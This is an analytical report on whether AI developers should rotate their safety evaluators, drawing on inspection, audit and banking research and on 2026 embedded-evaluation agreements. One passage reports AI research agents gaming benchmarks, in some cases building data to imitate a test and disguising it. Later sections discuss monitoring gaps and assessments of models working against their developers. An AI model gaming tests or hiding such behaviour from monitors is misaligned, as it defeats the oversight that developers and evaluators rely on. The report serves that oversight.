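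After the Soviet collapse, in the subfields with less new material, specialists' yearly output, weighted by citations, fell by about 22% relative to that of generalists. In the subfields that changed fastest, the estimates imply that it rose by roughly 40% relative to that of generalists. The generalists in those subfields also did 37% worse than generalists in slower-moving ones. The pattern held for mathematicians in Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs is unlikely to explain it.

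The researchers argue that specialists could absorb the new results faster and see which old problems they helped to solve, while generalists had to keep up with several subjects at once. When little was changing, generalists had time to keep up and could bring in ideas from other subjects that specialists had missed. Mathematicians' choice of co-authors fits this explanation, since specialists became more sought after in the fast-moving areas and generalists in the slower ones.

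This weakens the claim that fast change favours generalists, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI developers. Publishing a much-cited theorem is different from noticing a dangerous model. The "generalists" were all mathematicians, and none had changed fields as much as an evaluator who moves from biology to cybersecurity. The Soviet results added to what specialists knew without invalidating it, whereas a new model can make an old test worthless.

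A biology evaluator's knowledge of what makes a pathogen hard to grow should last for years, because the virus hardly changes. But models change every few months, so her knowledge of how to get a good performance out of a particular one may not last. The analogy with the mathematicians suggests that people who work on testing methods all the time are best placed to keep up with those changes. This favours pairing a subject specialist with a methods specialist more than rotating either of them.

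### What if AI can do the specialist's work?

More radically, AI systems might make specialist skill less valuable in any domain. The most relevant evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley. They set AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (here, giving way to a user's mistaken belief).

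Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the existing research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Then they looked at one another's results and tried again. On each of three to five benchmarks (standard tests), the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect score the method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

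The human comparison came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. In another experiment, giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

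The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents' winning entry was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The study therefore doesn't establish that agents would beat a specialist who had a week and the same computers. The participants also weren't necessarily the best in their fields, and 2.5 years is not a long career in one specialism.

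If a developer already has good tests for a problem, it now has less reason to rely on a specialist for the first plausible fix, because an agent can try far more ideas than a specialist can for the same money.

The results have much less bearing on the specialists who make the tests. Researchers chose the ten problems and checked the benchmarks extensively before any agent started work. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other situations, so it mattered that someone had picked several different ones. None of the ten problems was about help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a benchmark may not measure whether something would work in a laboratory or on a real network. Chen and colleagues envisage that people would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents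 find.

The agents also depended on specialists' published work. In a test on sycophancy, their score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the initial literature review, although this was a single run. Published papers would probably help less in a field where experts don't publish the most dangerous details.

Agents also need supervisors who know how tests can mislead. Monitoring, done largely by AI, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in some it had built training data to imitate a benchmark and tried to disguise it.

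This division of labour may not last. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which would take over part of an evaluator's job. Somebody would still have to recognise the first examples as failures. For now, developers would benefit from having their specialists spend less time proposing fixes for problems that already have good benchmarks, and more time designing tests and reading the transcripts that existing tests score as harmless.

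## Does long familiarity weaken an evaluator's judgement?

An evaluator who stays in one specialism for years builds skill in it, but usually works with the same products and colleagues throughout. Long familiarity with the people and models under examination can weaken judgement in three ways.

Routine is the most innocent way that familiarity can weaken an evaluator's judgement, because it involves no wish to favour anyone. Suppose a biology evaluator has run the same dozen tests on six models in a row. She knows which two tests usually turn something up, so she reads those transcripts closely and skims the rest. If the seventh model is dangerous in a way that shows up only in the other ten, she may miss it.

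A loyal evaluator wants to please her colleagues, or at least not to hurt them. After three years she knows the engineers who built the safeguards, and that a bad report would delay their launch. When a transcript could be read either way, she may give them the benefit of the doubt.

She may also be reluctant to reverse her own earlier verdict. Last spring she wrote that a model could not help a novice with a certain step, and a new test suggests that it could. To report this, she has to admit a mistake about a model that the public is already using. She may therefore search harder for flaws in the new test than if its result had matched her verdict.

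These problems need different remedies. New tests or a second reader could break a routine without anyone changing jobs. Evaluators who have grown loyal to the engineers need some distance from them. Someone else needs to review an earlier verdict, but its author could stay on the team. Most studies of rotation cannot separate the effects of the three problems, because a newcomer has none of the habits, friendships or past verdicts.

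### Returning to the same factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medical devices, and it often sends the same investigator back. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah examined how well the inspection results predicted product recalls. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

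An FDA investigator's findings on a first visit to a medical device plant were a good guide to later recalls, but findings on repeat visits were a much poorer one, as Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). A plant's overall risk of a recall also rose as the same investigator kept returning, regardless of the inspection results. The recall rate was 57% higher after a third inspection by the same person, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*.

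Recalls are a better measure here than the number of violations an inspector records. As Ball told Today's Medical Developments, earlier research on complacency had counted violations, and a plant may have fewer violations because it has improved. Recalls happen after the inspection, and an inspector's leniency can't hide them.

The 57% figure for long relationships rests on few inspections. An appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits, 1,285 second visits and only 285 third or later visits, about 6% of the sample. If the FDA tended to send investigators back to plants it was already concerned about, some of the extra recalls would have happened anyway, though that would less easily explain why the inspections became worse predictors. INFORMS estimated that rotating investigators would reduce recalls by 100 a year, or 20%, but nobody had yet tried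 the policy.

In Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), Rachna Shah, one of the three researchers, named "overly familiar relationships and unwanted complacency" as possible causes. The first involves loyalty, while the second is closer to routine. We can't tell from recalls alone how much each contributed.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a smaller effect among private auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply international brands. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare visits to the same factory. They also allowed for the fact that factories tended to have fewer violations at each successive audit.

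Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The company said that it chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that it was sending familiar auditors to the better factories. But the difference is small. Audits that the factory or its agent paid for had 8% fewer violations than those that the buyer paid for, a difference about twice as large. Some of the missing violations may also have been trivial ones that a returning auditor sensibly ignored.

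Short and colleagues also separated familiarity with a factory from experience of the work. Teams recorded more violations when their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, although each extra year added less than the one before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses also recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The best person to send was therefore an experienced auditor who had never seen the factory. This is a reason for AI developers to keep people in their specialism and change what they examine.

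Experience may not make every kind of inspector stricter. Short and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on government inspectors, who tended to become less strict with experience. Rotation may also slow audits. Several managers of auditing companies told the researchers that a returning auditor works faster because he already knows the building and the staff.

### A new partner on the audit

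Studies conflict on whether mandatory audit partner rotation, in which the client usually keeps the same accounting firm, improves audits.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied listed companies in China, where audit reports name the partners responsible, so researchers can see when one replaces another. They found that mandatory rotation improved audit quality, according to CUHK Business School, where Zhang works. Accounting and Business (2018), an accountancy magazine, reported that auditors made changes to the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. That figure is hard to interpret without the usual rate, since auditors also correct draft accounts in years without a rotation. The timing is more informative, because a newcomer's fresh eyes could explain only the corrections made after the handover, and the departing partner made the earlier ones.

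Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* found no evidence that audit quality declined, on average, the longer a partner stayed with a client. It also found little evidence that a new partner's fresh look helped. The study used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. According to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014.

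Several differences between the countries might explain the disagreement. At American audit firms, the next partner "shadows" the audit before taking charge. This preserves knowledge of the client, but the new partner takes over with a less fresh view. American partners also know that the regulator may inspect their files in any year, so they have a reason to be careful long before a successor arrives. And American law limits a lead partner to five years with a client, so the study can show that little goes wrong within that term, but not what would happen after ten or fifteen years.

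The American results still indicate that handovers matter. After a mandatory rotation, audits took more hours and clients paid lower fees, and both changes gradually reversed as the new partner settled in. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), Gipper and colleagues found that unscheduled early changes of partner were more disruptive than mandatory ones, and more likely to affect quality. The sudden changes at the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team look more like these early changes than like a planned rotation.

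Rotating auditors doesn't guarantee a fresh judgement. CUHK Business School has questioned how well China's partner rotation rule works when the incoming and outgoing auditors have close connections. Chinese partners may also return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who came back tended to treat their old clients more favourably. Clients whose auditors had demanded larger corrections just before the two years ended were more likely to get the old partner back, perhaps because some of them wanted a more lenient auditor. Rotation might likewise achieve little if two evaluators who work closely together swap model families and swap back a year later.

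### When a successor will see the file

A fourth effect of rotation starts before anyone moves. A person who expects a successor to inspect their work has a reason to report bad news before the successor finds it. The corrections that Chinese auditors made before a handover fit this effect.

The best evidence comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which uses data on 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies from the Argentine business of a large multinational bank. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and also rated its risk every month, so a bad rating could make the officer's own lending look foolish.

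The bank recommended that an officer stay with a company for no more than three years. The chance that a company's officer would change was below 5% a month for the first two and a half years, then rose sharply. Of the relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months. Officers could anticipate the change, and its timing depended only on when they had taken on the company. Hertzberg and colleagues compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies in the same month, so as not to mistake a real change in a company's finances for a change in an officer's honesty.

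A rating of 1 meant the lowest risk, and 2 meant a higher risk. At the end of the first year, companies rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than companies rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, the officer's ratings had become too optimistic and this difference had disappeared. By the end of the third year, with a handover close, the difference was 28 percentage points.

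Learning about their clients would not explain why the officers' ratings got worse before they got better. Computer ratings based on each company's accounts and repayment record showed no such pattern. The improvement was just as large among officers who ended up keeping their clients, which is the strongest evidence that expecting a successor was enough to produce it.

Officers behaved like this because of the effect on their careers. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. If she said nothing and her successor downgraded it, Hertzberg and colleagues found that the damage to her career was two to four times as large according to their introduction, and four to five times according to their results. The successor was not penalised for reporting bad news in his first six months, because nobody blamed him for the loan. Downgrades were about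 ten times as common in the six months before the expected handover as in the six months after it.

The researchers explain this with a small model. An officer is either skilled or unskilled, and the bank at first thinks each equally likely. A skilled officer's loan turns out well with probability *p*, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability *q*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. Both *p* and *q* are above one half. When an officer reports a bad loan, the bank learns that she probably lent badly, but also that she was alert enough to notice. Its new estimate of the chance that she is skilled is:

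(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

This is below one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*, so honesty hurts her reputation if the bad loan reveals more about her skill than her detection of it does.

Suppose that *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.65 (invented values) and that the loan's prospects don't change. If she reports the bad loan, the bank's estimate falls from 50% to 44%. If officers in her position normally keep quiet and nobody will replace her, the estimate stays at 50% when she says nothing, so she keeps quiet. Now suppose that a successor with an even chance of noticing the problem will replace her, and that the bank expects officers to be honest. If she keeps quiet and he reports the problem, the bank concludes that she both lent badly and failed to notice, and its estimate drops to 19%. If he misses it, the estimate rises to 59%. Keeping quiet now gives her an average of 39%, which is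 lower than the 44% she gets by reporting the loan.

The model helps to identify which evaluators have a reason to hide bad news. Someone who only measures an AI model isn't responsible for how dangerous it is, so *p* is one half, and reporting a danger can only improve her reputation for spotting one. (Whether AI developers reward people for finding problems is a separate question.) She does have a reason to hide bad news if she helped to design the safeguard that failed, or if she cleared an earlier AI model with the same fault. The loan officer study is therefore most relevant to evaluators' reluctance to reverse their earlier verdicts, and to jobs that combine building a safeguard with testing it.

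Two of the conditions behind this effect may be missing at an AI developer. All but one of the loan officers stayed with the bank until the end of the seven-year sample, so a successor's discovery could still harm their careers there. Evaluators who expect to leave within a year have less to fear from one. The effect was also absent among the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, whose reputations were already established. Scheduling a successor may therefore do little to change what a well-known head of evaluation reports.

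Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, agree that the fear of discovery disciplines loan officers, but they argue that rotation can also have the opposite effect. If much of what an officer knows is "soft" information, such as an impression of whether a borrower is trustworthy, managers can't verify it afterwards. When a loan goes wrong after a handover, they can't tell whether the old officer or the new one was at fault, so both have less reason to work hard.

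A successor can check an evaluator's work more easily than a loan officer's, provided that the evaluator keeps good records. The successor can rerun last year's test on a saved copy of last year's model and see whether the original score was right. It is much harder to check a judgement that an expert's hesitation didn't matter, or that an odd transcript was probably a glitch. A developer that wants to benefit from evaluators expecting a successor to check their work should ask them to record such judgements, and their reasons, at the time.

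### Favours between people who will meet again

Bribery is an extreme case of loyalty, since the official is paid for it. The effect of staff rotation on bribery is hard to study in real offices because those involved hide the bribes, and because governments often introduce rotation after a scandal, when everyone is already being more careful. Klaus Abbink therefore studied it in a laboratory.

In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink asked volunteers to play a game in which one person could bribe another, who played a public official and could return the favour with a decision that was wasteful overall. Some volunteers kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one at random every round. Changing partners reduced both the size of the bribes and the number of wasteful decisions. A briber needs to trust that the official will keep an agreement that no court would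 enforce, and two people who won't meet again have less reason to trust each other.

Later experiments agree more about how rotation affects officials than about how it affects the people who bribe them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, participants in both countries who played officials were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. The Germans who played companies expected this and offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, tested officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of companies that offered a bribe, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer wasteful decisions.

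These results apply only weakly to AI developers. An evaluator can go easy on a friend without being bribed, and favours at work are usually small, such as quick access to a new model or a good word at promotion time. An evaluator might also do a favour for a possible future employer. Participants in the experiments also changed partners every round, while colleagues at one company will meet again even if they stop working together. An evaluator who moves from one model team to another may still want the first team's goodwill. The experiments do support the narrow point that people find it harder to trade favours when they can't count on meeting again.

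### Testing successive models from the same colleagues

Almost all this evidence concerns rotating people between assignments within one profession, so it does not support moving a biology evaluator to cybersecurity or to a product team. Even the bribery experiments changed only the person on the other side of the deal.

The repeat inspections are the closest comparison to an in-house evaluator's work. She examines the work of the same colleagues every few months, and could reach her third "visit" in less than a year. Unlike an FDA investigator, she also spends time with them between evaluations. But the comparison is limited because a new model can behave quite differently from the last, while a device factory may look much the same from one visit to the next. The change might keep her alert or might make her old checks useless. Boredom also doesn't affect automated tests, so routine is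 likely to do most harm where people still choose which tests to run, which transcripts to read and when to stop looking.

In Anthropic's biology red-teaming, the experts who rated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could compare the two models directly, which a panel of new experts could not have done. But an expert who remembers giving Mythos 5 a score of 2 may start from that number when rating its successor. A developer could have both returning and new experts rate the same model and see whether the new experts give higher scores. If they regularly did, that would be some evidence of a problem with familiarity, though the new experts might also be easier to impress.

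The Chinese and American audit results are harder to apply, because an AI developer resembles neither setting closely. If no regulator inspects a developer's files, the developer can't assume that its evaluators will stay as careful over five years as American audit partners seem to. The Chinese rule brings in a partner who wasn't responsible for last year's accounts, and a colleague who helped write last year's evaluation is a much weaker substitute.

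The loan officer result may be the easiest to apply, because it doesn't require moving many people. Officers who kept their clients had rated them just as accurately as those who lost them, so Hertzberg and colleagues point out that a bank could rotate people at random and get much of the benefit at a lower cost. An AI developer might choose a few finished evaluations at random for a colleague to repeat, without telling the original evaluator in advance which ones. She could then work on biology for ten years and still expect somebody to check her work. The colleague should have had no part in the original verdict, since the bank's new officers could report bad news freely because they hadn't given the earlier ratings.

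A one-year term, like the one OpenAI announced for the leader of its Safety Advisory Group, could have a similar effect on someone who weighs evidence from many domains, because the leader would know that another person would soon read the same files. But such a short term may also tempt a leader to leave awkward questions for a successor. The bank chose three years, and Hertzberg and colleagues could not tell whether a shorter or longer term would have worked better.

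### Relief from disturbing material

Some red-teamers have another reason to want a change, which is that the work can be distressing. They have to write requests and read the responses to find out whether a model will write sexual material about children, encourage a suicidal user or describe torture. This can be worse than only reading such material, because a red-teamer may have to spend hours imagining what an abuser would ask next. Some content moderators, who do comparable reading for social media companies, have reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

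None of the studies of inspectors, auditors or loan officers measured harm from disturbing material, so they can't show how often a red-teamer should have a break. They also measured moves over years, while protection from such material depends mainly on how work is arranged from day to day. A red-teamer might spend two mornings a week on child-safety tests and the rest of the week on fraud or writing up results. She would keep her specialism, her manager and her knowledge of how earlier models failed. A permanent move would end her exposure, but the company would lose that knowledge, and someone new would have to read the material in her place.

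Even rotating staff over days spreads the exposure without reducing the total. If five people split the transcripts one person would have read, each reads a fifth, but more people are exposed. A company can reduce the total by having software sort the obvious cases and asking people to read only as many examples as a decision requires. Blurring images or hiding the worst passages until someone needs them would also help, although a reader who sees too little may misjudge how serious an answer is.

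Exposure may affect judgement as well as health. An evaluator who has read several hundred cruel answers could start to rate them as milder than she would have in her first week. A colleague who has been working on something else could rate a sample of the same answers to check whether the evaluator's standard has drifted.

Some people will want to stop this work altogether, and a rota won't solve the problem for them. They should be able to move to other red-teaming without proving they are ill or losing their place in line for promotion. Otherwise the people who most need to leave will have a reason not to say so.

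## How long do outside inspectors stay with one company?

Outside inspectors may work for years among the people they examine, so some regulators limit how long one person can stay with the same company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has raised its limit twice, from five years to seven in 1998 and to ten in a 2025 decision. People who lead the supervision of a large bank usually move on after three to five years. Outside evaluators at AI developers have often had only days, but the Apollo Research team that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 will have four months.

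### Nuclear power plants

Every American nuclear power site has at least two resident inspectors, who work full time from an office there, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector*. They watch operators and maintenance crews, and are the main NRC staff on site when something goes wrong. Under NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025), at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site must take place at night, on weekends or on holidays, and inspectors should avoid a predictable pattern. Residents get to know one plant in detail, while specialists from regional offices visit many plants and normally handle subjects such as radiation safety and security.

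The limit on postings is meant to protect inspectors' objectivity. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2013) describes an objective inspector as free from both "partiality and antagonism" towards the company that runs the plant. Six years of arguing with the same plant manager may therefore be as good a reason to move an inspector as friendship with him.

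The evidence for any particular number of years is thin. The resident programme began in 1978. NRC staff (1997) reported that the five-year limit then in force appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but they were already planning to try a seven-year limit because they also wanted inspectors to have more experience of their plants.

The latest increase had more to do with recruitment. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners allowed ten years because of "continued difficulty" in filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) explains that resident inspectors live near the plants they inspect, so a seven-year limit forces them to move house at least every seven years. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although the NRC had done worse in earlier years. The commissioners opened the job to physical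 scientists as well as engineers, and let inspectors telework full time for up to three years after a posting ends to spare them an unnecessary move.

Leaving a post empty may well be worse than keeping an inspector for a ninth year. But the assessment the commissioners ordered is about recruitment and retention, so its results could be favorable without showing whether inspectors find fewer problems in years eight to ten. The earlier research on repeat factory inspections gives some reason to check. In June 2026 the NRC wrote the ten-year limit into its rules for plants that make nuclear fuel, with new guidance on objectivity, according to its *Change Notice 26-028* (2026).

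The NRC appears to take more care over handovers than AI developers do. Its July 2025 manual allowed a new resident inspector to start up to 12 months before the old one left, and a new senior resident inspector up to six months before. At fuel plants the overlap is typically about three months, according to NRC (2026). Reactor sites have at least two residents, so when one is replaced, the other can usually remember the departing inspector's concerns. OpenAI left its top Preparedness post without a permanent holder for about eleven months.

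Inspectors who relocate should also normally stay at the new site for at least four years, which gives them time to use what they have learned. Promotion from resident to senior resident at the same site doesn't restart the four-year period.

The NRC also tries to keep inspectors objective during a posting. Residents spend at least one week a year inspecting another site to see how a different company does the same work. Under the 2013 policy, managers visited regularly, asked the plant's staff about the inspector, and assessed her objectivity in writing every year. Plant staff may give a strict inspector worse reviews than a lenient one, but managers also had to check whether the facts supported her findings.

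A complaint to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) revealed a gap in these rules. An inspector had completed a posting at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then become resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The office found no breach of policy. In 2024 the NRC had allowed senior managers to approve repeat postings at the same plant, even without a break, but kept the seven-year limit on a single posting. Two consecutive postings could therefore have totalled fourteen years. The office judged the guidance inconsistent and warned that it could make inspectors appear to have conflicts of interest. By July 2025 the manual normally required at least four years of other work before an inspector returned.

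Limiting how long resident inspectors stay at one plant also does nothing about industry influence on NRC managers. The same NRC Office of the Inspector General report says that at a meeting in August 2019, people from the nuclear industry asked NRC managers to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can start fires. A manager stopped the experiments that day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs. The industry had said the test procedures were inadequate, and the manager agreed, so this may have been an honest mistake. But nobody had documented the discussion as NRC policy required.

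### Large banks

Large banks also have supervisors who monitor them year-round. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reassigns the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. The Federal Reserve has a similar limit for the people who lead its supervisory teams. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Comptroller's office could do more to address the risk of regulatory capture.

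The European Central Bank (ECB) appoints the coordinator of each bank's supervisory team for three to five years, depending on how risky and complex the bank is. As a rule, the coordinator does not come from the country where the bank is based. National supervisors provide the rest of the team, including deputies who know the bank well and can brief a newcomer. Replacing the coordinator is less disruptive as a result, because most of the people who remember past disputes with the bank are still on the team.

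The ECB also separates continuous supervision from inspection. When inspectors visit a bank to examine one subject closely, someone from outside the supervisory team leads the visit. A coordinator who has grown used to the bank's explanations therefore receives findings from a colleague who hasn't. An AI developer could likewise have someone who doesn't usually follow a model family run one of its evaluations each year.

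### Southwest Airlines and the rotation bill

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns each large American airline its own office of inspectors, led by principal inspectors for subjects such as maintenance and flight operations. In 2008 the agency set no maximum term for them. Term limits became a political issue that year because of Southwest Airlines.

In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights with the inspections overdue. Southwest should have grounded them until it had inspected them, but it flew them another 1,451 times over about nine days. It then found cracks in several.

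The FAA's supervisor of maintenance inspection for Southwest knew the planes were still flying and let them continue. He also accepted the airline's report under a scheme that waives penalties for airlines that disclose a violation and stop it at once, although Southwest had not stopped. The airline's compliance manager was a former FAA inspector who had once worked for him.

The failure was partly due to neglect. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA staff had not reviewed Southwest's system for carrying out such safety orders since 1999. A review might have caught the problem before the airline did.

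Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the case to Congress and testified at a House hearing in April 2008. Boutris had complained about Southwest's maintenance records for several years, but his managers had not acted. The FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

In July 2008 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would have limited a supervisory inspector to five years with one airline. The Senate never passed it. An Independent Review Team, which the Transportation Secretary had appointed after the scandal, advised against compulsory rotation that September.

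The case offers evidence both for and against rotation. The supervisor had become far too accommodating, and a successor with no stake in his decisions might have grounded the planes. But a five-year limit would have helped only if it had expired before March 2007, and it would not have ended his acquaintance with the compliance manager, which dated from their time together at the FAA. The inspectors who exposed the problem also knew the airline well, and Boutris could recognise a pattern in its records because he had been reading them for years. The bill sensibly applied only to supervisors, since a rule that moved everyone might have moved Boutris before he found the pattern.

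Boutris had no one outside his own office who would act on a complaint. An AI developer's evaluators could be in the same position if they can only reach senior management through the person whose judgement they doubt. A second route for complaints works straight away, whereas rotation takes time to replace that person.

### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators have often had little time with an AI model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests to fit the available time.

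In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Later that month the two companies and four others signed an accord at the White House that included independent evaluation, without specifying how evaluators should work.

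Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that helps companies adopt Anthropic's products. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, and the evaluators behind it argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has discussed trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work. When Anthropic named Faculty, it was still deciding what evaluators could see and how they would report.

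Faculty is in a different position from an auditor who only receives a fee from the company being audited, because a harsh report could cost Accenture sales in another part of its business, even if Anthropic never mentions the possibility. As a large firm, Accenture can afford to lose one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit can, but its joint business with Anthropic may be worth more than the contract. Rotating the individual evaluators would do little about this, because each new person would still work for Accenture.

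### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for its first embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has collected the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators announced.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, snapshots from training, relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them.

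METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. It had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors but have not agreed on its scope.

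Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A second stay of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027, with deeper access and information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to a contractor. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but it is less of an inspector than the others.

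Apollo will publish two reports and state in each what it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction weakens the report. It can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

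These terms are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results.

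The rule about conversations has a reasonable purpose, since a remark over lunch may be wrong or out of context. But such remarks are a large part of what someone learns by working inside a company instead of testing its systems from outside. Suppose three engineers tell an Apollo researcher that nobody reads the alerts from a certain monitor on weekends. She can look for records that prove it. If there are none and OpenAI won't confirm it, she can report only that she asked.

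Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made much the same criticism. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase that meets its commitments under the White House accord. They may well meet those commitments, because the accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

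### Working for two developers at once

According to Reuters, which cited a person with knowledge of the talks, AI developers were discussing in October 2026 whether to bar embedded evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time, and whether to have employees watch them work. The developers feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor.

An inspector who has spent four months reading OpenAI's training records would know things that Anthropic would like to know. If she later inspected Anthropic, she could give some of them away by accident, just by asking an unusually good question. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends its resident inspectors to another site every year because comparison keeps them objective. An evaluator who has seen only one developer's monitoring may think it is normal for half the alerts to go unread.

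The bar's effect would depend on whether it applied to people or to whole organisations. METR was investigating incidents at Anthropic in the same autumn that it agreed to examine OpenAI's training run. If the bar applied only to individuals, METR could send different people to each company, and they could share methods while keeping each company's details separate, as accounting firms do with competing clients. If it applied to organisations, METR would have to choose one developer and depend on it for access to unreleased models. That would probably damage METR's independence more than a leak would damage OpenAI.

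The small number of evaluators makes a strict rule even harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent verification, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Placing a team the size of Apollo's at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, who would cover only one subject. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the developers during their careers.

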